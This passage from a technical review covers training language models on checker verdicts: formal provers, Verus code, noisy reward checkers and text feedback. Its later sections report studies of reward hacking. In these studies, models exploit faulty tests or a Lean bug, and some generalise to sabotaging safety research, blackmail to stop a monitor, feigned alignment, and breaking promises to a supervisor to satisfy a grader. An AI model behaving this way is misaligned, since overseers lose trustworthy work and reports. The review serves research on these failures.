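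- *Sudoku.* On puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid, only the largest models gained. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps near zero.

The small models were poor at judging solutions, but a short program could have checked the Sudoku grids perfectly instead. Even so, the two smallest Qwen-2 models solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, which would have left very few correct solutions to train on.

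Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and the model solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. This decline also occurred when a much larger model judged the answers, but not when Song and colleagues replaced the model's own judgement with the answer key. They conclude that the model had settled on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

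### Starting ability, statements and compute

A formal checker determines which answers to keep, but training also needs a model that sometimes succeeds and statements for it to practise on. Four systems show what it can take to provide these. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. In *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), Lin, Tang and colleagues trained two smaller provers and published their weights. ByteDance described another Lean prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PSV, which applies expert iteration to Rust programs in Verus.

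| System | Starting ability | Statements | Choice of difficulty | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Pretraining on code and maths, then 300,000 steps from human Lean proofs | About 80 million, which a Gemini model translated from 1 million problems | Favours new statements and those with mixed results | 100,000 TPU-days for translation, 80,000 for the main training |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3 models, fine-tuned on another prover's proofs | Translated problems, subgoals from failed proofs, model-written variants | In reinforcement learning, only statements with a pass rate above 0 and up to 75% | 144 H100 chips for one stage of data generation |
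| Seed-Prover 1.5 | An earlier prover trained on Lean's verdicts | Public collections and translated textbooks | Drops statements the model proves easily or never | More than 1,000 reinforcement learning steps |
| PSV | A Qwen2.5 coding model with 3 billion parameters | 274 translated specifications, plus new ones the model writes | Requests new specifications at four levels of difficulty | About a day on eight graphics cards |

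A TPU is Google's own AI chip. DeepMind spent more computing time on translating statements for AlphaProof than on the main training run.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current goals as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses these outputs to choose which partial proofs to extend, and Lean executes each tactic.

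The translated statements were often wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator got 60% right on the first try. A mistranslated statement can still be useful practice, because it is a precise claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof's scheduler gives more search time to statements the system has recently failed to settle, and lowers the priority of those it always or never proves. The network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, including some human proofs. Hubert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the network learns tactics by imitating those in successful proofs, as in expert iteration.

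As this training went on, AlphaProof solved more and more problems that it had not trained on, using the same amount of search. By the end it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps per problem, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. Lean and the search method did not change, so the training must have improved the network's suggestions and estimates.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on a single target theorem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then trains on these variants and the theorem itself in the usual loop. The table gives the percentage solved in each of two sets, 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition.

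| Method and compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much compute as 12 TPU-hours of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Increasing search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam. At that rate, another factor of 1,000 would have added about 12 and 13 points. Training on variants added 14.6 and 16.7. Search with a fixed network probably has diminishing returns, so training likely helped more than these figures suggest, but we can't determine how much from the table.

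At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of this training. The resulting network is specialized for one theorem. Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves a stored population of programs, this method changes the generator, but the next problem starts from the same general network.

AlphaProof was much weaker in combinatorics than in algebra or number theory. With 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems from past IMOs, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translator was also weaker in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its translations were correct, compared with 81.3% in algebra. Combinatorics problems may be harder to prove in Lean, but a shortage of good practice statements could produce the same pattern.

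### Training and revision in Goedel-Prover-V2

Lin and colleagues first trained Goedel-Prover-V2 on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an existing prover with 671 billion parameters, and by a smaller version of it. They then used their own models to produce more training proofs, and finished with reinforcement learning.

Some researchers made new statements from the model's failed proofs. A failed proof attempt may still contain a sensible intermediate goal, which a Lean command can extract as a separate, easier theorem. The goal may be false, so the researchers also add its negation to the collection. The model can then practise on these statements even when it can't prove the original one.

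MiniF2F is a set of school competition problems. With 32 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of them, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 84.6% with 8 billion parameters and 88.1% with 32 billion. The Goedel models therefore did more than copy their teacher, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, though part of the gain may come from the Qwen3 models they started from.

Goedel-Prover-V2 can also revise a failed proof using Lean's messages. The table shows what percentage of the 244 MiniF2F problems the larger model solved, with and without up to two revisions per attempt.

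| Attempts per problem | No revision | Up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| 64 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| 128 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 256 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| 1,024 | 91.8 | 92.6 |

With the same number of attempts, revision adds about one to two points. But an attempt with two revisions contains three drafts, so 64 of these attempts should be compared with up to 192 single drafts. In that comparison, revision adds less than a point, or one or two problems. Revisions still use fewer tokens than new drafts, because the limit was 40,000 tokens for an attempt with revisions and 30,000 for a single draft.

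A test with up to five revisions and more room in the prompt gives better evidence that Lean's error messages help. With this setup, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of the problems, slightly more than 8,192 attempts without revision (92.2%). When Lin and colleagues removed the error messages but kept the revisions, performance fell clearly. On PutnamBench, two revisions raised the number of problems solved in 32 attempts from 43 to 57 out of 644.

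The model's ability to revise proofs came partly from training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of corrected proofs, then used half of the reinforcement learning inputs to train it to correct failed proofs. Tan's Dafny model, which rarely repaired a failed program, was not trained on such examples.

In the later stages of training, the model's success rate on the first try rose, but its success rate within 32 attempts fell. Song and colleagues' explanation can't account for this drop, because Lean had rejected every wrong proof. As in training on maths answers, the model may have come to favour some correct methods over others. Lin and colleagues reduced the drop by averaging the trained model's weights with its weights from before training.

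### From Seed-Prover 1.5 to full marks on PutnamBench

ByteDance's researchers chose training statements that their starting model could sometimes prove, because training requires occasional success. Before reinforcement learning, they removed statements that the model could not prove with any of several prompts and those it proved more than three times in a trial. The earlier *Seed-Prover* (2025) also used a model to write easier variants of problems that were too hard.

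The new prover's success rate on the remaining statements rose from about 50% to nearly 90% over more than 1,000 training steps. The prover can call Lean, search its library and run Python during an attempt, and the average number of these calls fell from about 15 to 10. The prover's score on 200 PutnamBench problems rose along with its success rate in training.

In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the trained prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and the full system solved 580. The full system adds a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and another that turns them into Lean lemmas for the prover to attempt. One of the second model's rewards depends partly on another language model's judgement, because Lean can check that the lemmas fit together but not whether they divide the problem usefully.

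*Numina Fuse* (2026) reports that several provers had solved all 672 problems in the current version of PutnamBench by September 2026. One of them, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, took an average of about six hours and $74 per problem and used about 18 lemmas per proof.

These results don't show how much training on Lean's verdicts contributed. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, eight within the exam time. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system, built without fine-tuning a model, that also solved all 12. It has separate agents for planning, checking and writing Lean, and revises the proof plan when an attempt fails. The developers of the general-purpose models it uses may have trained them on Lean proofs, so its success doesn't mean that such training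 is unnecessary.

PutnamBench no longer distinguishes the best provers from one another. The Lean project has a harder public benchmark, made up mostly of problems that mathematicians have already proved. Axiom's prover leads it with 264 problems solved.

### A model that writes its own practice problems

All of these pipelines need a large supply of statements at the right level. In PSV, the model writes specifications as well as solutions.

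In each round, the model makes ten attempts at every specification in the collection, and Verus checks the programs. The trainer keeps at most one verified program per specification and fine-tunes the original model on the programs it kept. The model then receives a sample of specifications, labelled by how often it solved them, and writes new ones at a requested level of difficulty. Wilf and colleagues train only on successes because Verus can reject a correct program, and penalising every rejection would sometimes penalise correct work.

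The table gives first-try success rates. The specifications tested in the first column were also the starting set for training, though the model never saw human solutions to them. The other two columns cover new tasks.

| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Expert iteration without new specifications | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
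| Full PSV | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| PSV without checking the solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| PSV without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| PSV with a fixed set of example specifications | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

Most of the gain required both the checker and the new specifications. When Wilf and colleagues trained the model on every program it wrote, right or wrong, its success rate on MBPP was 11.3%. When they kept the checker but added no new specifications, the rate was 11.0%. With both, it was 25.3%. The difficulty labels mattered much less, probably because the model could only roughly control difficulty. It solved 55% of attempts at the specifications it had written as easy and 36% of attempts at those it had written as hard.

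Expert iteration can be useless with a small collection of specifications. When the researchers used only MBPP's 78 specifications, the model solved 3.8% of those tasks on the first try, compared with 6.5% for prompting. When they added new specifications based on those 78, the rate reached 36.8%. Increasing the number of new specifications from 1,000 to 32,000 per round raised the rate from 22.3% to 44.3%.

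Writing the new specifications gradually also helped. Writing 1,000 in a single round gave a first-try success rate of 21.0% on Dafny2Verus, while writing them in five rounds of 200 gave 42.3%. In later rounds, the model could base its new specifications on what it had just learned to solve.

Wilf and colleagues call the training signal "non-exploitable", but this is true only relative to the specifications. Verus doesn't check whether the specifications the model writes describe useful programs, so some of the practice could be trivial. The gains on MBPP and HumanEval, whose specifications the model didn't write, are evidence that much of the practice wasn't trivial.

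PSV improved first attempts more than it expanded the set of problems the model could solve. On MBPP, it raised first-try success 2.3-fold compared with expert iteration without new specifications, while success within ten attempts rose from 31.2% to 41.5%. On HumanEval, success within ten attempts rose from 20.0% to 23.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

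## Checkers with faults, and models that learn the faults

Lean's kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, but most checkers used in training do make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of their error rates. Maths answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7–14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. Test suites tend instead to accept wrong solutions. On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Language models that act as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

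The damage to training depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the model can learn to cause the mistakes.

### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever else is true of the answer. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. With exact verdicts the gap between them is 1. Now it is:

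(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

In the earlier example of eight solutions, the two correct ones had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six −0.25. Suppose the checker accepts wrong solutions at a rate of a = 0.1 and rejects correct ones at a rate of b = 0.2. Correct solutions then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, and the group's mean is 0.275. The average advantages become +0.525 and −0.175, which are 0.7 times the old values. In about 2% of such groups, the checker rejects both correct solutions and accepts at least one wrong one, so the update favours the accepted wrong solutions. Over many groups, though, training still favours correct solutions.

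If a + b equals 1, correct and wrong answers get the same average reward, as they do with random rewards. If a + b is more than 1, wrong answers get a higher average reward, and training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO over a whole training run. In their simplified model, the share p of wrong answers changes at this rate:

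−η × (1 − a − b) / σ × p² × (1 − p)²

As before, η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only the factor 1 − a − b determines whether p rises or falls. While it is positive, p falls towards zero, so noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random, training began to make the model worse at the predicted noise level.

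Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so a delay can still lower the final score. In the same experiments, the model scored 20.8 without noise. When 1 − a − b was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, so the two kinds of error are not quite interchangeable even when the gap is the same.

Noise can also lower the success rate at which training settles if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a fixed penalty. The noise weakens the push towards correct answers but not the penalty's pull back towards the starting model, so the two balance at a lower success rate. For a model that starts at 20% and a penalty weight of 1, the paper's formula gives about 68% with exact verdicts and 50% with the error rates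 in the example above. With a penalty one tenth as strong, both figures are close to 100%.

Models also differ more than either theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions and still trained a Qwen2.5 model to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although 1 − a − b was 0.4.

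### Errors that come in groups

A checker's errors within a group are often not independent. For example, a checker that can't parse fractions will reject all eight correct answers to a question whose answer is 3/4. This doesn't change the average advantages above, but the noise averages out more slowly than it would if the errors were independent.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this on 24,998 groups of eight maths solutions from a small Qwen2.5 model. The correlation between the checker's errors in the same group was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the checker is either right about all eight or wrong about all eight. A group of eight therefore carries as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent solutions, by a standard formula from survey statistics, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). The correlation was 0.47 for fractions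 and 0.69 for square roots, but about zero for answers with units.

This doesn't show that one error makes another more likely on the same question. If errors are more common on some questions than on others, pooling the questions produces a correlation even when the errors on each question are independent. Xin did not separate the two explanations, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the caution.

Shared errors may also do less harm than scattered ones. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues that the survey describes, flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping only 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One plausible reason is that GRPO updates the model based on differences in reward within a group. Flipping all the verdicts in a group of eight failures creates no difference, but flipping one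 makes a wrong answer score higher than the rest.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Now suppose one kind of wrong answer always passes the checker. On some question, the model gives a correct answer 20% of the time, this wrong answer 2% of the time, and other wrong answers 78% of the time. The checker accepts 2 of every 80 wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, so a is 2.5% and b is 0. By the formula for random errors, this checker should be much better than the noisy one in the earlier example.

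But the special answer gets the same reward as a correct one. Under the simplified update that multiplies each option's probability according to its advantage, the probabilities of both grow at the same rate until the other wrong answers disappear. The model ends up giving correct answers 91% of the time and the special answer 9% of the time. The checker now accepts every wrong answer the model still writes, so *a* has risen from 2.5% to 100%, and the checker's verdicts cannot reduce the 9%.

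On a question that the model can't solve, only the special answer gets a reward, so training pushes its share of the model's answers to 100%. Training also reinforces a trick that works on every question more often than a correct method, which may help on only a few.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding faults to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and tracked their true accuracy throughout.

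| The checker's fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | Collapses |

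According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with exact verdicts, 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language. Models that inserted the polite word still worked through the sum and mostly got it right. Models that inserted the programming language's name also wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered better when it wrote code, but here the code replaced the arithmetic.

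The effect of a fault depends on what else the model does in the outputs that trigger it. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the advantage an exact checker would give to all outputs with the trigger. If the average is negative and the trigger is already common, accuracy collapses. If the average is positive, accuracy usually levels off. A rare trigger with a negative average tends to disappear before the model learns to use it.

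A checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how good the trained model will be. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. The researchers then halved this range by accepting errors on only one side. The checker made fewer false acceptances at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

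False rejections are usually less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. But if a checker rejects every answer on a subject, the model cannot avoid rejection and learns nothing about that subject.

Models trained with real checkers have learned the checkers' faults in some cases but not in others. When researchers used a language model as the judge on maths problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. With a set of weak Python tests, the training reward was too high, but accuracy on other tests was unaffected and the false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they surveyed that the main danger is false acceptances that a model can trigger. Their conclusion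 fits the controlled experiments, but they warn that several central results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge.

### Faulty theorems in Lean

A Lean benchmark can be wrong even though Lean checks every proof, because the problems have to be translated into Lean and the translation can be wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem. These totals count the same problem again in each version, and half of the certified defects (199) are places where ProverBench assumes something without proof.

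Many of the other warnings come from Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A theorem that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean.

Some defects make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed theorems that two provers had failed to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter version then proved three of them and Kimina-Prover proved two. Other defects make a problem too easy. Some statements in the ProofNet benchmark were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark with both kinds of defect can still produce a plausible overall score.

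In training, a theorem that cannot be proved mostly wastes attempts. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is worse, because training rewards the prover for finding the contradiction instead of doing the intended mathematics.

The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let one tactic report success when the kernel had not properly checked the theorem, and at least three published DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs depended on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues infer that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence that provers will find every such loophole, but they show that a prover can get past a sound kernel.

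### Coding tests that a model can exploit

Passing a test without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to do this in exploitable coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the effects as spreading well beyond code, with the models reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their trainers' aims.

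Jose and Stastny reproduced the basic result with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems. They hinted in the prompt at ways around the tests, and altered the tests so that correct programs failed. This made b 100%, so accepting even a few wrong programs put a + b above 1. By the end of the successful runs, the model exploited the tests nearly every time. These models also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague or using blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models trained with the loopholes closed did not get worse in this way.

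Adding a sentence to the training prompt to state that exploiting the tests was acceptable largely prevented the wider effects. The model still exploited the tests, but it scored about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never learned to exploit them. Since the rewarded behaviour was much the same, the harm seems to come from what the model associates with that behaviour. Training the model beforehand on documents with the same message did not prevent the wider effects. The model spoke more favourably about reward hacking, but after training on the exploitable tests it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents.

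Other attempts have had different results. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from changing the prompt. A forum post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describes a model that learned some exploits through reinforcement learning alone and sometimes found new ones, but did not become misaligned more broadly. Exploitable tests can cause wider harm but don't always, and researchers have not yet established which differences in training matter.

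### Siding with the grader

Besides particular exploits, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style they were trained to believe the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

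They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with European law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it was not simply getting better at absorbing the documents.

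In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on what the documents said the grader rewards.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Models that had learned to exploit coding tests also shifted their coding style further towards the grader's preference. With that training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

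The evidence that a model's tendency to follow its grader grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the trend was weak on some of them. It also doesn't show that faulty checkers caused the increase. Højmark and colleagues argue that almost any reward, even an accurate one, reinforces following the grader. If so, fixing the checker removes the reward for particular exploits but may not stop a model from learning to follow whatever grades it.

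### How well the remedies work

If the trainer knows the rate a at which the checker passes wrong answers and the rate b at which it fails correct ones, the trainer can replace each verdict, 1 or 0, with (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would if the checker made no errors.

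The correction adds no information about which answers are right. Once the trainer subtracts the group's mean, the correction only multiplies the result by 1/0.7, which makes the training step larger. A larger step can still help if a drift penalty is limiting how much the model changes. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models and gained up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in code. But if a wrong answer always passes, a larger step doesn't help, because it goes in the wrong direction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against errors that a model can exploit. A related correction failed on wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

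Better checkers help, though often less than their accuracy would suggest. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, consulting a small language model whenever a maths checker rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points. A far more accurate maths checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. For code, repairing the 18 worst test suites in one collection removed about half the expected false acceptances. But in another study, where language models wrote the repairs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct program.

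In one set of experiments, retraining a judge on the meaningless outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found outputs that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

A check not used in training can reveal problems that the training reward misses. On a set of logic puzzles, the reward kept rising, but true performance fell behind from about step 250, and only a stricter checker showed the gap. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a check can lose its value if the model recognises it as another grader and adapts its output to satisfy it.

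If an exact checker takes too many resources to run on every training step, it can also be used on only some of them. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, models that would otherwise have levelled off recovered most of their lost accuracy. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases, the models still learned to trigger the faulty checker's error in nearly every answer, but they also got the arithmetic right. The faulty checker then accepted everything and no longer influenced training, so the models learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

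## Training that turns error messages into better first attempts

Reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts discards the error messages that come with them. One way to use these messages is to put them in the prompt, let the model revise its answer, and reward the revision as well. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The model became much better at second attempts, but on most tasks its first attempts were no better than after ordinary training.

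Llama 3.1 8B was trained on logic puzzles and competition maths. After each first attempt, a much larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote a critique. Llama then tried again with the question, its first attempt and the critique in the prompt.

### Why practice at revising barely helps the first draft

Call the question x₀, the first attempt y₀, the longer prompt x₁ and the revision y₁. The two kinds of training maximise different averages:

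- ordinary training: the average of r(y₀), where the model writes y₀ given x₀
- two-attempt training: the average of r(y₀) + r(y₁), where the model writes y₁ given x₁

Both contain the same term for the first attempt. The critique appears only in x₁, so learning to use it raises the second term. The objective doesn't require the model to write from x₀ alone what it can write from x₁. The model uses the same weights for both prompts, so some of the skill could carry over, but it can earn the reward without that.

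The reward can even weaken the training signal for getting the first attempt right. In these experiments, a run normally ended as soon as an answer was correct, so the total reward was 1 whether the model succeeded on the first attempt or on the revision. If the trainer credits that total to the first attempt, a wrong draft that the model can repair 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 1 for a correct draft. This difference shrinks as the model gets better at repairs.

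The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which characters always lie. In Shortest Path, it has to find a route through a grid. In Binary Matrix, it has to find the distance from each cell to the nearest 0.

| Task | First attempt, untrained | First attempt, ordinary training | First attempt, two-attempt training | Second attempt, two-attempt training |
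|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 |

Two-attempt training improved first attempts, but it improved them more than ordinary training did only on Binary Matrix. Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves, this made little difference to first attempts, so the content of the critiques had contributed almost nothing to them.

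Binary Matrix is a large exception, and the paper doesn't explain it. The untrained model solved one puzzle in a thousand, so it rarely had a success to learn from in ordinary training. Revisions may have supplied the first successes, after which the model could do the task without help.

The second-attempt scores somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the critic could give away the answer. In one published maths example, Llama's only mistake was in the final addition, and the critique included the correct sum, 56,841, which was the answer to the problem.

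### Training the first attempt on the revision

Song and colleagues' first method has the model learn to produce the revision from the original question. The model writes y₁ with the critique in view, and the trainer then updates the probability of y₁ given x₀:

update = advantage of y₁ × gradient of log P(y₁ | x₀)

The idea dates back to at least 2022, when Snell, Klein and Zhong trained a model to produce, without extra context, what it had written when given that context. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues gave models natural-language feedback on their first answers, then fine-tuned them on the revisions that were improvements. Their method trains only on good revisions, whereas Song and colleagues' method also makes bad ones less likely.

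Strictly, the update should include a correction factor, P(y₁ | x₀) / P(y₁ | x₁), because the model wrote y₁ under a different prompt. The correction is a product over all the tokens, and on AIME problems the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 10⁶². Song and colleagues dropped the correction. This biases the update, but training was more stable and the results were better.

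The choice of baseline, the average that the trainer subtracts from each reward, also affects what the model learns. GRPO-style training would subtract the mean reward of the revisions. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and the critiques then lead to eight correct revisions. The mean reward is 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the eight good examples. This happens more often as the feedback becomes more reliable, from 66% of groups of eight when 95% of revisions succeed to 92% when 99% do.

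Song and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward of the first attempts. In the example, that mean is 0.25, so each correct revision has an advantage of +0.75. If every revision is correct, the update disappears only when every first attempt is also correct. In their tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, this baseline gave clearly better first attempts than the usual one.

### Predicting the critique

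The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt. It adds a loss of −log P(critique | question, attempt) to the two-attempt objective. Every failed attempt comes with a critique, so the model gets a training signal even from a problem it has never solved.

It is less obvious why this should improve the answers. Song and colleagues analyse a simplified model and argue that a network learns only a few features of a problem from rare successes, while critiques force it to represent more. With this method, the model can also write its own critiques when no critic is available.

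Both methods raised first-attempt scores well above those of ordinary training. Training on revisions reached 80.2% on Knights and Knaves and 83.0% on Shortest Path, and predicting critiques reached 88.0% and 90.5%. The gains on MATH-500 were smaller, at 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points over ordinary training. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, which may be why puzzle scores improved so much more than maths scores.

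The critiques came from a model about 30 times the size of Llama, so some of the gain may reflect knowledge the larger model passed on. An error message from a compiler or proof checker would contain much less of it. Replacing the critiques with bare verdicts gave worse results in the version that trains on revisions, so this method depends on what the feedback contains.

### A learned critic in the training loop

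Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, got better first attempts by rewarding only the final revision. One would not expect this from Song and colleagues' result. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution, so they first trained Qwen3-8B as a critic to write the feedback it would give if it could see the correct solution.

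They then put this critic in a loop with a second Qwen3-8B, the generator, which had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator revised its solutions using the critic's feedback and earned a reward if its last answer was correct. Only the generator's weights changed. On maths problems that the original Qwen3-8B had sometimes solved, the generator's success rate on its first attempt, without the critic, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original had failed in all 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. Using the same extra computation for ordinary training gave no gain.

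The difference from Song and colleagues' result may come from where training started. When ordinary training has stalled, many groups of attempts contain no correct answer. If feedback turns a few of those failures into correct revisions, the trainer again has something to reward, and what the model learns from those revisions can also improve its first attempts. Binary Matrix may be an earlier example of this.

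The trained critic did little to improve first attempts. When the generator wrote its own feedback during training, and no part of the system had access to a reference solution, its first-attempt success rate over both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With the trained critic, it rose to 31.2%. The critic helped more when it was also available at test time, when the generator reached 43.3% after 20 rounds, compared with 39.4% with its own feedback. Wu and Raghunathan did not train a generator with uninformative feedback, so the gain in first attempts may come largely from practice at revising.

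### Rereading a failed answer with the error message in view

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), described by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), doesn't need a revision. It uses one model in two roles. The *student* is the model prompted with only the question x. The *teacher* is the same model prompted with x and feedback f, such as an error message. The method has four steps.

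1. The student writes an answer y.
2. A checker runs it and returns feedback f.
3. The teacher goes through y token by token. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. The trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

loss = sum over positions t of KL( P(· | x, y before t) ‖ P(· | x, f, y before t) )

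Here KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)) over all tokens v. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The trainer holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update, since otherwise the update could reduce the divergence by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

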